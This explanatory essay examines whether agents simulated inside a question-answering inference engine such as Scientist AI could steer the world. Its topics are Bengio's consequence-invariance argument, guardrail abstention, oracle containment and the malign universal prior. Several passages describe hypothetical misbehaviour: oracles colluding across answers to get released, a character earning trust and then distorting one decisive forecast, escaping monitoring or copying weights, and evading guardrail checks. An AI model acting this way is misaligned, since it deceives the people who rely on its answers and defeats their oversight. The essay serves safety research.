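# How much a simulated agent could influence the world through probabilities, hypotheses and explanations

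## The inference engine, the simulated agent and the three kinds of output

An inference engine is a computer system that answers questions by estimating probabilities from data. It takes no other action, such as sending emails, running experiments or moving money. Some AI safety researchers want to build very capable AI this way because they think a system that only answers questions has far fewer ways to do harm than one that acts. But people act on answers. A regulator might approve a drug, or a bank might refuse a loan, because of a probability the engine estimated. If something inside the engine had its own aims and could distort that estimate, it would have some influence on the world through the people who read it. The amount of influence would depend on what the engine outputs and what kind of thing is distorting it.

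### How Scientist AI answers a question

The example here is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a world model that generates theories to explain data, combined with a machine that answers questions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, now develops it with colleagues at the research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current design. Parts of this design are still a specification. For example, the paper lists what the data pipeline must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it.

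The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for which the Predictor returns 0.05. Each query pairs a statement *y* with a context *x*, and the Predictor returns Q(*y* | *x*). Training pushes this number towards the Bayesian posterior, the degree of belief an ideal reasoner would reach after starting with a broad range of causal explanations of the world and reweighting them by how well each accounts for the data. The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

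Unlike ordinary text, the Predictor's training data explicitly separate facts from claims. Direct measurements, the outputs of executed programs and proven theorems enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a "communication act", a record that a certain source made a certain claim at a certain time. The dataset would therefore record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. Whether the Earth does so is a separate, unobserved variable that the Predictor has to estimate from the rest of the data.

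The design adds the Explainer for questions that are too hard to answer in one pass through a network. The Explainer proposes a small set of further statements that bear on the question, and the Predictor estimates whether each is true. The system averages over several such sets to reach a final probability. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a proof sketch, because someone with a good sketch can be more confident in a conjecture than someone guessing from the axioms alone. The system can return the proposed statements with the probability so that a reader can inspect the reasoning.

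The designers do not require the Explainer to be neutral. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call the Explainer the generator and the part that judges its output the estimator. They accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, but think this does no harm as long as the estimator is neutral.

Ordinary program code, the Scaffold, stands between these components and the user. Before it releases a number *q*, it queries the Predictor about the effects of the release. The designers have named some harmful event H in advance, and the Scaffold computes

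Δ = logit Q(H | release *q*) − logit Q(H | release nothing),

where logit *p* is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and where a negative difference counts as zero. If Δ reaches a set threshold, the Scaffold abstains and returns the symbol "noprediction". LawZero illustrates the rule with a user who submits the statement that certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance of success at 55%, and the chance that releasing this figure leads to a designated harm at 30%. If the chance of that harm without the release were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7, and any sensible threshold would block the answer.

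An engine of this type can output probabilities, hypotheses and explanations, which leave a simulated agent very different amounts of room to influence the world. A probability is one point on a fixed scale, given in answer to a question someone else chose. A hypothesis comes from an open-ended set, so proposing one means leaving others out. An explanation is written in language, which allows many choices of emphasis and phrasing. In Scientist AI, the explanation consists of statements the Explainer proposes, so it overlaps heavily with the hypotheses. The overlap would be smaller in an engine that writes ordinary prose.

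### Characters inside a language model

Bengio and colleagues start the Predictor from random weights and mention pretrained language models only as a basis for experiments. But a pretrained model already contains a great deal of knowledge, so anyone who wanted a working inference engine soon would probably be tempted to begin with one. That complicates things, because such models learn from text that people wrote for their own purposes.

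In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use a short story to show what this requires. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The model continues the story by having David write a lukewarm reference, which hurts Linda's chances. To write that continuation, a model needs some representation of what David wants and what he believes Linda knows. A *simulated agent* is a character with goals, like David, that a model represents in order to predict text or data and whose choices may shape the model's output.

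*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes more exactly what a model would have to infer. It defines a persona as the hidden traits, values and style that stay constant across one speaker's documents. The text also depends on the situation, since the same person writes formally at work and casually to friends, but inferring the persona makes the text easier to predict. The claim that pretraining teaches models to simulate personas is still a hypothesis, as the paper acknowledges.

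The evidence for it has grown, though. Persona vectors are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits, and researchers can push a model along one to strengthen the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these vectors were already present after 0.22% of the pretraining of OLMo-3, a language model, and could still steer the finished assistant. Marks and colleagues started a reply for Claude Opus 4 with a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips. Nothing in the assistant's later training plausibly rewarded that goal, but stories about rogue AI often mention it, so the simplest reading is that the model filled in a stock character. All of this evidence comes from text models and chat assistants, and most of it concerns traits like sycophancy rather than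 sustained plans. It makes it likely that a pretrained inference engine contains characters, but doesn't establish that they would try to steer anything.

A person could have any of several distinct worries about such an engine. Suppose a mining executive wants a permit and is inclined to understate the risks of his mine.

An engine can contain an *honest model of an agent*. It has to represent the executive's aims to estimate the probability that he will understate the risks, and it may output 85%. His aims are part of the subject matter, like the geology. Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction between predicting agents and being one.

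In the case of a *simulated agent whose choices shape the output*, the engine answers a question about the mine with whatever the executive would say. His aims now influence the answer, even though the network is only predicting. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, makes the general point that a pure predictor will not seize resources to improve its predictions unless it is predicting an agent that would do so.

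A *goal held by the network as a whole* would not belong to the executive or any other character, and it could persist whichever character the network was simulating. Marks and colleagues describe two opposed pictures of today's assistants. In one, the network is an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask for its own ends. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own. Anthropic's *persona selection model* leaves open whether the training after pretraining adds goals beyond those of the simulated characters.

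Starting from random weights does not by definition rule out the simulated agent. Bengio and colleagues consider a posterior that explains the data "through a hidden strategic actor", and they intend their formal safety argument to show that training rarely produces a Predictor that such an actor makes dangerous.

### Two readings of a language model's probabilities

Language models produce probabilities, but that alone doesn't make them inference engines. Given the prompt "This drug prevents migraine. True or false?", a model assigns some probability to the next word being "true". This is the probability that a text which begins this way continues with that word. LawZero warns against reading it as the probability that the drug works.

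The gap becomes clear once one allows for different possible writers. If *c* stands for a writer whom the text might have,

P("true" | text) = Σ P(*c* | text) × P(*c* writes "true" | text),

with the sum running over all the candidates. Suppose the passage looks like a manufacturer's leaflet with probability 0.8 and like an independent review with probability 0.2. The leaflet would call the claim true 99% of the time, and the review 60% of the time. The model should then give "true" a probability of 0.792 + 0.12, or about 91%. The evidence about the drug may support only 60%. Both numbers can be correct, since they answer different questions. And if one of the candidate writers picks words for their effect on the reader, an accurate forecast of the text reproduces that choice. The same applies when the model writes out "60%" in words, because the written figure is also a piece of predicted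 text.

Hubinger and colleagues explain the limitation by comparing pretraining to predicting what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world end up as text in a training set. A user can tell the model that certain text exists but can't directly tell it that a fact is true, and the predictions it returns are also about text. They conclude that trusting a model's chain of reasoning means trusting whichever reasoner the model is predicting.

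Recent experiments suggest that a network's statements may not match its internal representation of what is true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had language models play historical figures such as Darwin. They then applied truth probes, simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones, and scaled the scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1. After training on 300 question-and-answer pairs in character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in 98.4% of tests. Yet the probe scores of false claims that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05, and when asked whether it was sure, the model maintained such claims 14.2% of the time.

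That effect is fairly shallow, and other kinds of training went deeper. Instilling a character through a written constitution raised the same score by 0.124. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly malicious raised the score of false statements about historical evils by 0.28. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probes may be tracking something close to truth, such as how coherent or likely a statement is. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) also presents contrary evidence, from replaying role-play conversations to a Gemma model. The model's internal signals of factuality stayed roughly stable for generic questions but could change dramatically for questions tied to the conversation. So a character's statements are a poor guide to what the network represents as true, and reading the network's internals is safer only to the extent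 that the character has not altered them too.

Scientist AI is designed to be trained directly on whether claims are true. Whenever the data record that someone asserted a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's truth among its candidate explanations, and the Predictor must estimate the probability that the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues assume that the network would then distinguish "this is true" from "people write this", and they propose testing this assumption with pairs of queries that differ only in that respect.

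### What counts as influence

Suppose a simulated agent does shape an answer. Its influence is the difference between what happens after that answer and what would have happened after an honest one. For an event E,

influence on E = P(E | release the agent-shaped answer) − P(E | release the honest answer).

Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest if the data and the prior determine it, without regard to its effects, and they accept that an honest answer can be mistaken. If an honest engine gives a wrong probability because it has too little data, that is an error but not a case of influence. The honest baseline is less clear for hypotheses and explanations, because an honest engine could usually have offered several equally fair selections. It can also be unclear for probabilities when announcing a probability changes how likely the event is.

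The Scaffold uses a different baseline, silence, which suits its task of deciding whether to release an answer at all. But silence is a bad baseline for measuring what a simulated agent achieves, since honest answers change the world too. Suppose a storm is approaching a city, and the chance of mass casualties is 40% with no forecast. An honest forecast lowers it to 5%, because most people leave. If a character understates the risk in the forecast, fewer people leave, and the chance is 15%. That is much safer than silence, so Δ is zero, which gives no reason to withhold the forecast. Compared with the honest forecast, however, the character has added ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A comparison with silence would also count the honest forecast's 35-point reduction as an effect of the engine's output, even though no agent contributed to it.

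For example, a ministry asks an inference engine for the probability that a dam will fail within a year. The ministry always drains the reservoir if the reported probability is at least 10%, and otherwise leaves it full. The evidence supports a 9% chance of failure with the reservoir full, so the honest answer is 9%. The engine runs on a pretrained language model, which represents a character who cares what happens to the reservoir. The character's influence is the difference between what happens after the ministry receives the engine's answer and what would have happened if that answer had been 9%.

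## The case that such outputs leave too little room to steer

In the dam example, the character can change one number, and the ministry will either drain the reservoir or leave it full. The case for question-answering systems starts from how little the character can do. An agent with ambitious aims, such as escaping its operators' control, would usually need a long series of well-chosen moves. If it can only supply answers, and training has not favoured answers for their effects, such a series may almost never occur.

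### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) gave an early version of the argument in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. They define an oracle as an AI whose only action is to answer questions. They assume, as a worst case, that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that its overriding goal is to be released, and that at least one output it could produce would eventually lead to its release. If the oracle can write anything, it will therefore write such an output.

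Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick from a list, L, of answers that its designers believe are safe. In the most extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". Neither word is likely to get the oracle released, however intelligent it is. For longer answers, the designers could estimate K, the length of the shortest message that might lead to a release, and permit only messages shorter than K. Short answers can still be useful. For example, L could be a list of companies on a stock exchange. The oracle's reward would then range from 1 for picking the week's best-performing share to 0 for picking the worst.

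The protection gets weaker as answers accumulate. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and a second oracle for the rest. Each oracle would choose from a safe list, but nobody has established that all 1,024 combinations are safe. If the designers can verify and reward the first half before asking for the second, Armstrong and O'Rourke see no problem. If they can only judge the halves together, the oracles can collude on a dangerous message. A single oracle could also spread such a message across its answers to several questions, so its reward must depend only on its next answer.

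The short list is attractive because it works whatever the oracle wants, so it would also work against a simulated character. But it only protects against outputs like those that get an oracle released, and a false "no" to a question about a dam can still do a lot of damage. The list is also better suited to an oracle that answers a few questions than to an inference engine, which might answer millions.

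Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design addresses the oracle's motive instead, by rewarding it only in occasional rounds when an automatic system checks its answer and nobody reads it. Bengio and colleagues take this approach much further. They describe earlier work on oracles as trying to contain a superintelligence that was already fully formed, and they propose to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place.

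### Training that ignores consequences

LawZero's central requirement is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never favours a Predictor for what its answers would bring about. LawZero illustrates the danger with a footballer who plays for Brazil and also wants to forecast the World Cup correctly. He can predict that Brazil will lose and then play badly. Rewarding him for accuracy alone gives him a reason to lose on purpose. A Predictor could likewise learn to make its predictions come true if its training scored it on events that its own answers had affected.

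To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues fix the dataset before training begins. The training objective, the update rule and the rule for choosing which saved version of the network to keep may depend on how well the Predictor explains that dataset, but not on the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. For example, engineers couldn't release ten versions and keep the one with the fewest forecasting errors over the next month, because that version might have pushed events towards its own forecasts. They may record what happened after a release, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

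The Predictor still learns to forecast consequences. It must be able to answer questions like "If the system released 9% for the dam, how likely would the ministry be to leave the reservoir full?" Training compares its answer with the Bayesian posterior and gives no credit for whether the reservoir ends up full or empty.

There is also a formal version, which treats invariance as a symmetry. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. Let σQ be the Predictor that answers each query as Q would answer the reshuffled query. The training objective J is consequence-invariant if

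J(Q) = J(σQ) for every such σ,

and the training process is consequence-invariant if it is exactly as likely to go from σQ to σQ′ in one step as from Q to Q′.

Suppose a future coin flip will decide whether firm A or firm B wins a contract. One permitted reshuffling reverses the coin's result, which swaps the winner. A training process that favored Predictors whose answers helped firm A would behave differently after the swap, so it would fail the test. This fits Fornasiere and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness as breaking a symmetry between outcomes by preferring one when all else is equal.

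Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior passes this test. A partly trained network almost certainly won't, because its errors will be lopsided, so they impose the condition on the training process instead. Their random-walk example shows which kinds of steering a fully invariant Predictor could not carry out. But the condition doesn't cover any future variable that the past already determines, and it can only be as neutral as the prior. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the condition would be hard to verify from a system's behaviour, and that they haven't fully worked out how the formal condition relates to the informal rule.

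Even perfect consequence-invariance would remove only the reward for steering. A network might still acquire a harmful pattern of answers by accident, and most of the safety argument is about how unlikely that is.

### How the guardrail multiplies the errors a plan needs

The Scaffold limits steering partly through its abstention rule, which blocks any release that would raise the predicted log-odds of the harmful event H by at least a threshold α. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor a Guardrail when the Scaffold uses it to apply this rule.

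Using log-odds makes the rule sensitive to rare disasters. If an answer would raise the chance of a catastrophe from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the probability would rise by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but the log-odds would rise by about 4.6. A threshold of 0.1 would block that answer. When the original risk is small, this threshold would allow it to rise by at most about a tenth.

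The harm estimate comes from the same Predictor as the answer, so a character that has distorted one may have distorted the other. The safety argument allows for this. A Predictor that helps a harmful plan along must underestimate the harm of each release the plan depends on, and these underestimates must be consistent with one another and with whatever cover story explains them. Its ordinary predictions must also stay good enough that people keep using it.

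Bengio and colleagues apply this to the case where the best explanation of the data involves a hidden malicious agent. If the posterior gives that explanation a lot of weight, it also assigns a higher probability to harm, so the Guardrail withholds more. People could also discover the agent by querying the engine for its explanation of the data. The danger arises if the network departs from the posterior, either by giving the malicious explanation more weight than the evidence supports or by giving plausible explanations while underestimating harm. The training objective penalises both departures as errors.

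I think this is the best part of the case about simulated agents, but it holds only if the engine's target is the honest posterior. A network that learned to predict text could represent the agent well and still answer as the agent would.

### Harms that no single mistake would cause

The argument covers only harms that a single wrong prediction is very unlikely to cause. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of a system that copies its weights to an outside server, persuades its operators to turn off monitoring, or helps a single actor accumulate power. They think an intention to cause such an outcome would be recognisable, because the system would reliably reach a result that undirected behaviour would almost never reach. A search for such a rare outcome needs some signal that it is getting closer, and consequence-invariant training does not provide one.

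Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, used the board game Go to explain why Predictors with high agency are rare. Against a reasonable opponent, perhaps one move in 100 is good enough, and a game takes roughly 100 such moves. A random player would find a winning sequence with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. Bengio scores agency by the logarithm of this probability, in bits, and argues that Predictors with a high score fill an exponentially small part of the space of all Predictors.

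The 2026 paper applies the same idea to a chatbot that talks to people about their mental health, with the Predictor as its Guardrail. Here H is severe psychological harm to a number of initially healthy users. To cause this harm, the chatbot would probably have to influence each person gradually over a long period, and the Guardrail would have to judge each harmful turn safe. With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, the Guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors. Suppose 1% of Predictors at a given training loss would make any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that would make all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

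Bengio and colleagues add that the 1% is only illustrative and that their theorem does not assume independence. The multiplication in the example, however, is valid only for independent errors. If the errors have a common cause, such as a single goal, a Predictor that makes one of them may be quite likely to make the rest. The example does show why it's reasonable to distinguish a long campaign of manipulation from a single bad forecast, but it doesn't show how rare dangerous Predictors are in any actual network.

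### The bound and its proof

Training the Predictor until its average error is very small doesn't rule out a harmful pattern of errors, because such a pattern may barely affect the average loss. Suppose the true chance of harm from some release is 30% and the Predictor reports 1%. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of error, is about 0.78 nats for this mistake. If the training objective averages over a billion equally weighted queries, 10,000 such mistakes add less than 0.00001 nats to the loss. Two Predictors with nearly identical losses could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

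Bengio and colleagues deal with this by comparing Predictors that have about the same loss. They divide the range of possible losses into narrow bands of equal width and look at the share of dangerous Predictors in each. A Predictor counts as dangerous if running it behind its Guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, over the whole deployment, compared with a system that always abstains. These log-odds are calculated using the honest posterior. Unlike A_safe, α applies to one answer at a time.

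Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so it yields a probability distribution over Predictors. Write ν₀ for this distribution at the start and ν_t for the distribution after *t* steps. The bound has two factors:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any loss band at the start.
- C_bad is a ceiling on how many times training can multiply the dangerous share within any band, at any step.

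The theorem states that, at every step of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes three lines. Write D for the set of dangerous Predictors and B for a loss band. The total probability of D is a sum over the bands:

ν_t(D) = Σ ν_t(D | B) × ν_t(B).

Each ν_t(D | B) is at most C_bad × ν₀(D | B) by the definition of C_bad, and that is at most C_bad × R_shell by the definition of R_shell. The band probabilities ν_t(B) add up to 1, so the whole sum is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

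If one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in the worst band at the start, and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000 (the factor called C_bad), the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If instead one in a million is dangerous at the start and training makes every Predictor in that band dangerous, C_bad is a million and the bound is 1. The theorem still holds, but it rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is algebraic once one grants a limit on C_bad, so the reassurance it offers depends almost entirely on the reasons for thinking that the starting share and C_bad are both small.

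### Why the two factors might be small

The argument for a small R_shell is geometric. Picture the Predictor's departure from the honest posterior as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each query it can answer. Only some of these dimensions matter for a given harm. In the simplest version, the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, there are *d* dimensions, and *m* of them matter. The harm-relevant dimensions then account for *m*/*d* of the arrow's squared length on average. The chance that they account for a larger share *v* is at most

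exp[−(*d*/2) × D(*v* ‖ *m*/*d*)],

where D(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)).

For instance, suppose there are a million dimensions and 10,000 of them matter, so the average share is 1%. If a Predictor became dangerous once the share reached 2%, the chance of that would be no more than about 10^−850 under the formula. Even doubling the average is nearly impossible, because so many dimensions average out. Several patterns might each lead to the harm, and the paper's fuller bound multiplies by the number of such patterns, but by the paper's estimate this should make little difference next to an exponent of that size.

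This doesn't assume that errors are independent, but it does assume that harmful directions aren't especially easy to fall into. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent can collapse if harmful departures line up with directions in which many networks have nearly the same loss. A real network computes all of its billion answers from shared weights, so a change to those weights changes many answers together.

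R_shell is also less obviously small than it can seem. The theorem requires dangerous Predictors to be rare in every band, including the low-loss bands, where the networks predict well and are presumably quite capable. Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that they need this stronger claim. Its support has to come from the geometry, because the fact that random networks are too incompetent to carry out complicated plans doesn't show that dangerous Predictors are rare among capable networks.

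For C_bad, the argument relies on consequence-invariance. Training changes a network according to features such as its errors, its gradients and the curvature of the loss, none of which directly indicates that a Predictor would cause H. Training could still concentrate probability on the dangerous set, but only if danger happened to correlate with something the optimiser responds to. One proposed test is to check whether, among Predictors with similar loss, such features predict membership in a proxy for the dangerous set. If they do, C_bad may be large.

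I find this argument more convincing than the one for R_shell, at least when applied to goals that would have to arise from nothing. It gives a specific reason why the optimiser would not search for harmful networks, and it suggests an experiment that could prove it wrong.

### Limits the authors state

Neither factor can be computed in practice. Red-teamers could search for dangerous Predictors within a narrow loss band, and finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Finding none would not confirm it, because dangerous Predictors might be too rare for the search to find but still common enough to be a concern. A stricter safety limit doesn't solve this, because lowering A_safe makes more Predictors count as dangerous, which can raise R_shell.

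The design also relies on a data pipeline that has not been built yet. The pipeline would separate facts from claims, a step called contextualization. If it worked badly, "this release will cause harm" might come to mean something closer to "people would say that this release will cause harm". The paper argues that an isolated misunderstanding of this sort would not be dangerous, since only misunderstandings that coordinate towards H matter. But it treats the underlying claim about meaning as an assumption to test.

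Answers that are acceptable individually may also add up to something harmful. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the Scaffold would release 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of H by 0.05. If their effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 5, which would take the chance of harm from 1% to about 60%. Armstrong and O'Rourke's pairs of safe answers have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues therefore also need to assume that even a perfectly honest Predictor would stay within A_safe over the whole deployment. They suggest that a budget for total risk could enforce this, but leave the details to future work.

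The result has other limits. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes it as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The result doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. The theorem also concerns only a single Predictor, and it measures safety by expectations under the honest posterior, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in an interview that the guarantee is that the AI will not do something bad of its own accord. Wiblin notes that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice.

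None of these limits is unusual for a theoretical safety argument, and the paper deserves credit for stating them. But together they mean that the theorem describes what would have to be true for the Predictor to be safe, without showing whether a real system would meet those conditions.

### Starting from a pretrained language model

The theorem measures both factors from the distribution of Predictors at the start of training, and Bengio and colleagues specify that training starts from random weights. Fornasiere and colleagues explain that this helps because a persistent goal requires many coordinated choices, which a random network is very unlikely to make by chance.

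There are practical reasons to start from a pretrained model. According to Wiblin's summary, LawZero has raised about $35 million, while training a frontier-scale model from scratch would cost billions. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models, and that one staff member hopes to integrate LawZero's method into what other companies have already built. The 2026 paper does not extend its theorem to a pretrained start, but we can use its definitions to work out what would change.

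The algebra would still hold, since it works for any starting distribution that meets the theorem's conditions, but some of the reasons for expecting a small bound would no longer apply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a billion random networks in some loss band is dangerous, but one in a hundred pretrained networks is. If we count pretraining as part of training, R_shell may stay tiny, but C_bad has to be large enough to cover a ten-million-fold increase. If we start counting after pretraining, C_bad may be small, but R_shell is at least 1%. The bound is at least 1% either way, because redefining the starting point only moves the risk from one factor to the other.

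Nobody has measured whether the dangerous share is higher among pretrained networks. But the main reason for thinking the share was tiny was that coordinated errors rarely arise by chance, and pretraining supplies coordination that doesn't depend on chance. For example, pushing a network along a single persona vector can change its behaviour across many prompts. If a direction like that also lowered many harm estimates, one change could produce errors that would otherwise take thousands of separate accidents. This possibility weakens the argument for a small R_shell but doesn't show that R_shell is large.

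A random start also lets engineers set up a new network so that its estimates begin near 50%. A dangerous underestimate requires a probability well below that, so the network starts away from the errors that matter most. The paper includes a term for how far the starting distribution favours or disfavours such errors, and notes that this kind of start can disfavour them. A pretrained model already gives confident answers to many questions, so it would lack some or all of this protection.

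Consequence-invariance holds only partly for a pretrained language model. Predicting the next word in a fixed body of text doesn't reward a network for the effects of its outputs, so ordinary pretraining can satisfy the informal rule. But the network can still produce a character who chooses words for their effect, because the people who wrote the text did so. Bengio and colleagues expect models that imitate human writing to imitate human drives. Their design guards against this with contextualized data and a random start, but a pretrained engine would have neither at the outset. The later training that turns a language model into an assistant is worse in this respect, since it often rewards answers for their effect on human evaluators. A builder who wanted to keep as much of the argument as possible should start from the model before that stage.

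The theorem applies least well to the most likely version of the project, in which someone fine-tunes one finished model. All the starting probability is then on a single network, so the dangerous share of its loss band is either 0 or 1, and counting patterns of errors cannot show which. The theorem also requires that training never reach a set of Predictors that had zero probability at the start, but the first update would normally do so. Adding random noise to the weights could technically fix this, but the band would then consist mostly of near-copies of one model, and these would probably share whatever characters that model contained.

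Part of the case still holds for a pretrained engine. If it is limited to two permitted answers, it still has only two to choose from. A harmful plan must still get past many Guardrail checks, although one character might be able to distort them all. Bengio and colleagues also have a simpler fallback result that doesn't depend on the starting distribution. If the Predictor converges to the honest posterior, and that posterior is safe behind its Guardrail, the deployed system becomes safe in the limit. This result could apply to a pretrained engine if enough training on contextualized data actually brought it to the posterior. But it gives no assurance about networks that stop short of the limit, as every real network does.

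Bengio and colleagues propose experiments in which they would fine-tune a pretrained model with their objective and compare its safety and accuracy. A particularly useful test would be to push the fine-tuned model along its persona vectors and measure how its harm estimates change. If one push still lowered thousands of estimates together, the independence calculation for the chatbot would be irrelevant to the fine-tuned model. If the estimates didn't change, that would be the first real evidence that the argument can hold for a model that starts out pretrained.

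## The case that a few decisive answers are enough

Bengio and colleagues designed their safety argument for harms that require many coordinated errors, but some important decisions depend on a single answer. In the dam example, the honest probability of failure is 9%, and a character who wants the reservoir emptied only has to report 10%. The ministry then drains a reservoir it would otherwise have left full, so the character's influence on that event is 1, the largest possible value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between 9% and 10% is about 0.0006 nats, less than a thousandth of the divergence for an engine that reports a 1% risk when the true risk is 30%, so training would penalize such an error only very weakly.

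To influence the world, a character simulated by a question-answering system may only need to answer well until people trust the engine, and then distort an answer on which a lot depends. People who worry about these systems therefore don't have to claim that the character could run a long campaign through its answers.

### Answers that act through people

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examine various methods of controlling an oracle. They think an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous.

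An oracle can only answer questions, but its answers are dangerous if people act on them. Even without robot arms or an internet connection, it can cause a sluice gate to open if the ministry in charge follows its advice. Its influence on any question is roughly that of whoever defers to it, so a short answer that hardly matters in a classroom can have enormous effects in a central bank. How far real decision-makers would defer is an empirical question, but people are unlikely to pay for a very capable oracle and then ignore it.

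Answers can also change which questions come next. Suppose a health ministry asks ten yes/no questions about its research budget, and each answer determines which project it funds and what it asks next. There are 1,024 possible sequences of answers. An honest oracle gives the sequence that the evidence supports, but one with the goal of preventing a certain vaccine could search for a sequence that never leads to it and in which every answer looks like a defensible judgement call. The Predictor's lack of memory makes this planning harder but not impossible, because the ministry would probably include earlier results in the context of each new question.

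### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

The 2025 paper that introduced Scientist AI explains that a chess-playing AI has a goal because it prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier trained to give accurate probabilities does not have one. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that one could easily train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess player if someone treated its outputs as moves, even though the network itself had not changed.

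A short program could play chess as White by using the classifier to estimate the probability that White wins after each legal move, then playing the move with the highest probability. The program contains no chess strategy, so all the skill comes from the classifier. A company could choose investments the same way, and a government could choose policies.

Another participant replied that powerful agents are worrying because they select their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An honest oracle's answers depend only on what is true. Suppose the operator rewires the program so that it plays the lowest-rated move. An honest classifier would give the same ratings as before, and White would lose. An agent that knew about the rewiring and selected its ratings to make White win would reverse them.

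This is a good reply to the claim that an oracle is always as much of an agent as any other system. Bengio and colleagues similarly accept that a larger system may act, provided that its goals are written in explicit program code or held by people, and that nobody trains the Predictor on the results. For example, a chess program built on an honest classifier has only the goal its programmer gave it.

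But the objection still matters if a simulated agent shapes the ratings, because the program will carry out that agent's choice automatically. Suppose the classifier rates 30 moves in each of 40 positions, and all but two of the 1,200 ratings are accurate. In the deciding position, it rates the only winning move slightly too low and a blunder slightly too high. The program plays the blunder, which a human player might have stopped to question, and White loses even though the classifier's average accuracy is excellent.

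### How agents inside a hypothesis could earn trust

In a pretrained language model, such an agent could come from the human writing in the training data. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2016 that hostile agents could also arise in an idealised reasoner that had never read any text. This reasoner starts from the *universal prior*, also called the Solomonoff prior, which assigns a weight to every program that might be generating the data and roughly halves that weight for each extra bit of length. The reasoner drops or downweights programs that predict badly and bases its forecasts on the rest.

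Christiano imagines that people in 2020 build a camera for an AI, condition the universal prior on the camera's output, and use the resulting predictions to make economically significant decisions. The intended hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. That program may be quite long even if the laws of physics can be stated briefly, because it also has to locate Earth, then this camera, and then specify how the light reaching the sensor becomes a string of bits.

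Other short programs simulate different universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu's 2020 summary of the argument, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few rules. Very simple laws can produce complex results, and in some such universes agents with preferences will probably evolve. The program only has to describe the laws that eventually produce these agents, not the agents themselves.

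Suppose the agents discover that their universe has a very short description. They might realise that anyone who uses the universal prior will have their universe among the hypotheses. If that person uses the prior to make important decisions, the agents would gain some control over those decisions by controlling their universe's output. So they work out which features of their universe a program would most simply read out as data, and start to control those features.

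The simulated agents gain weight only if they predict the camera correctly. They can't see it, but they can study which kinds of civilisation would use a universal prior and for what, then imitate the data those civilisations would feed into it. Christiano calls this stage "getting our foot in the door", in a passage that *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* quotes. The agents would spread their efforts over many places where a universal prior is used, in proportion to how much they care about each.

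Focusing on important decisions could give these agents an advantage over the intended hypothesis. Christiano calls this advantage the *anthropic update*. As an invented example, suppose it takes 100 bits to single out our camera from everything else in our universe, but only 60 to single it out from the data streams on which important decisions depend. Agents who imitate only the important streams need 40 fewer bits. This multiplies their relative weight by about a trillion, which can offset a lot of extra complexity elsewhere. Christiano thought it plausible that such agents start with more than a millionth or a billionth of the weight, excluding programs that do nothing interesting. A billionth corresponds to about 30 bits, so this is a very large share by the standards of the universal prior.

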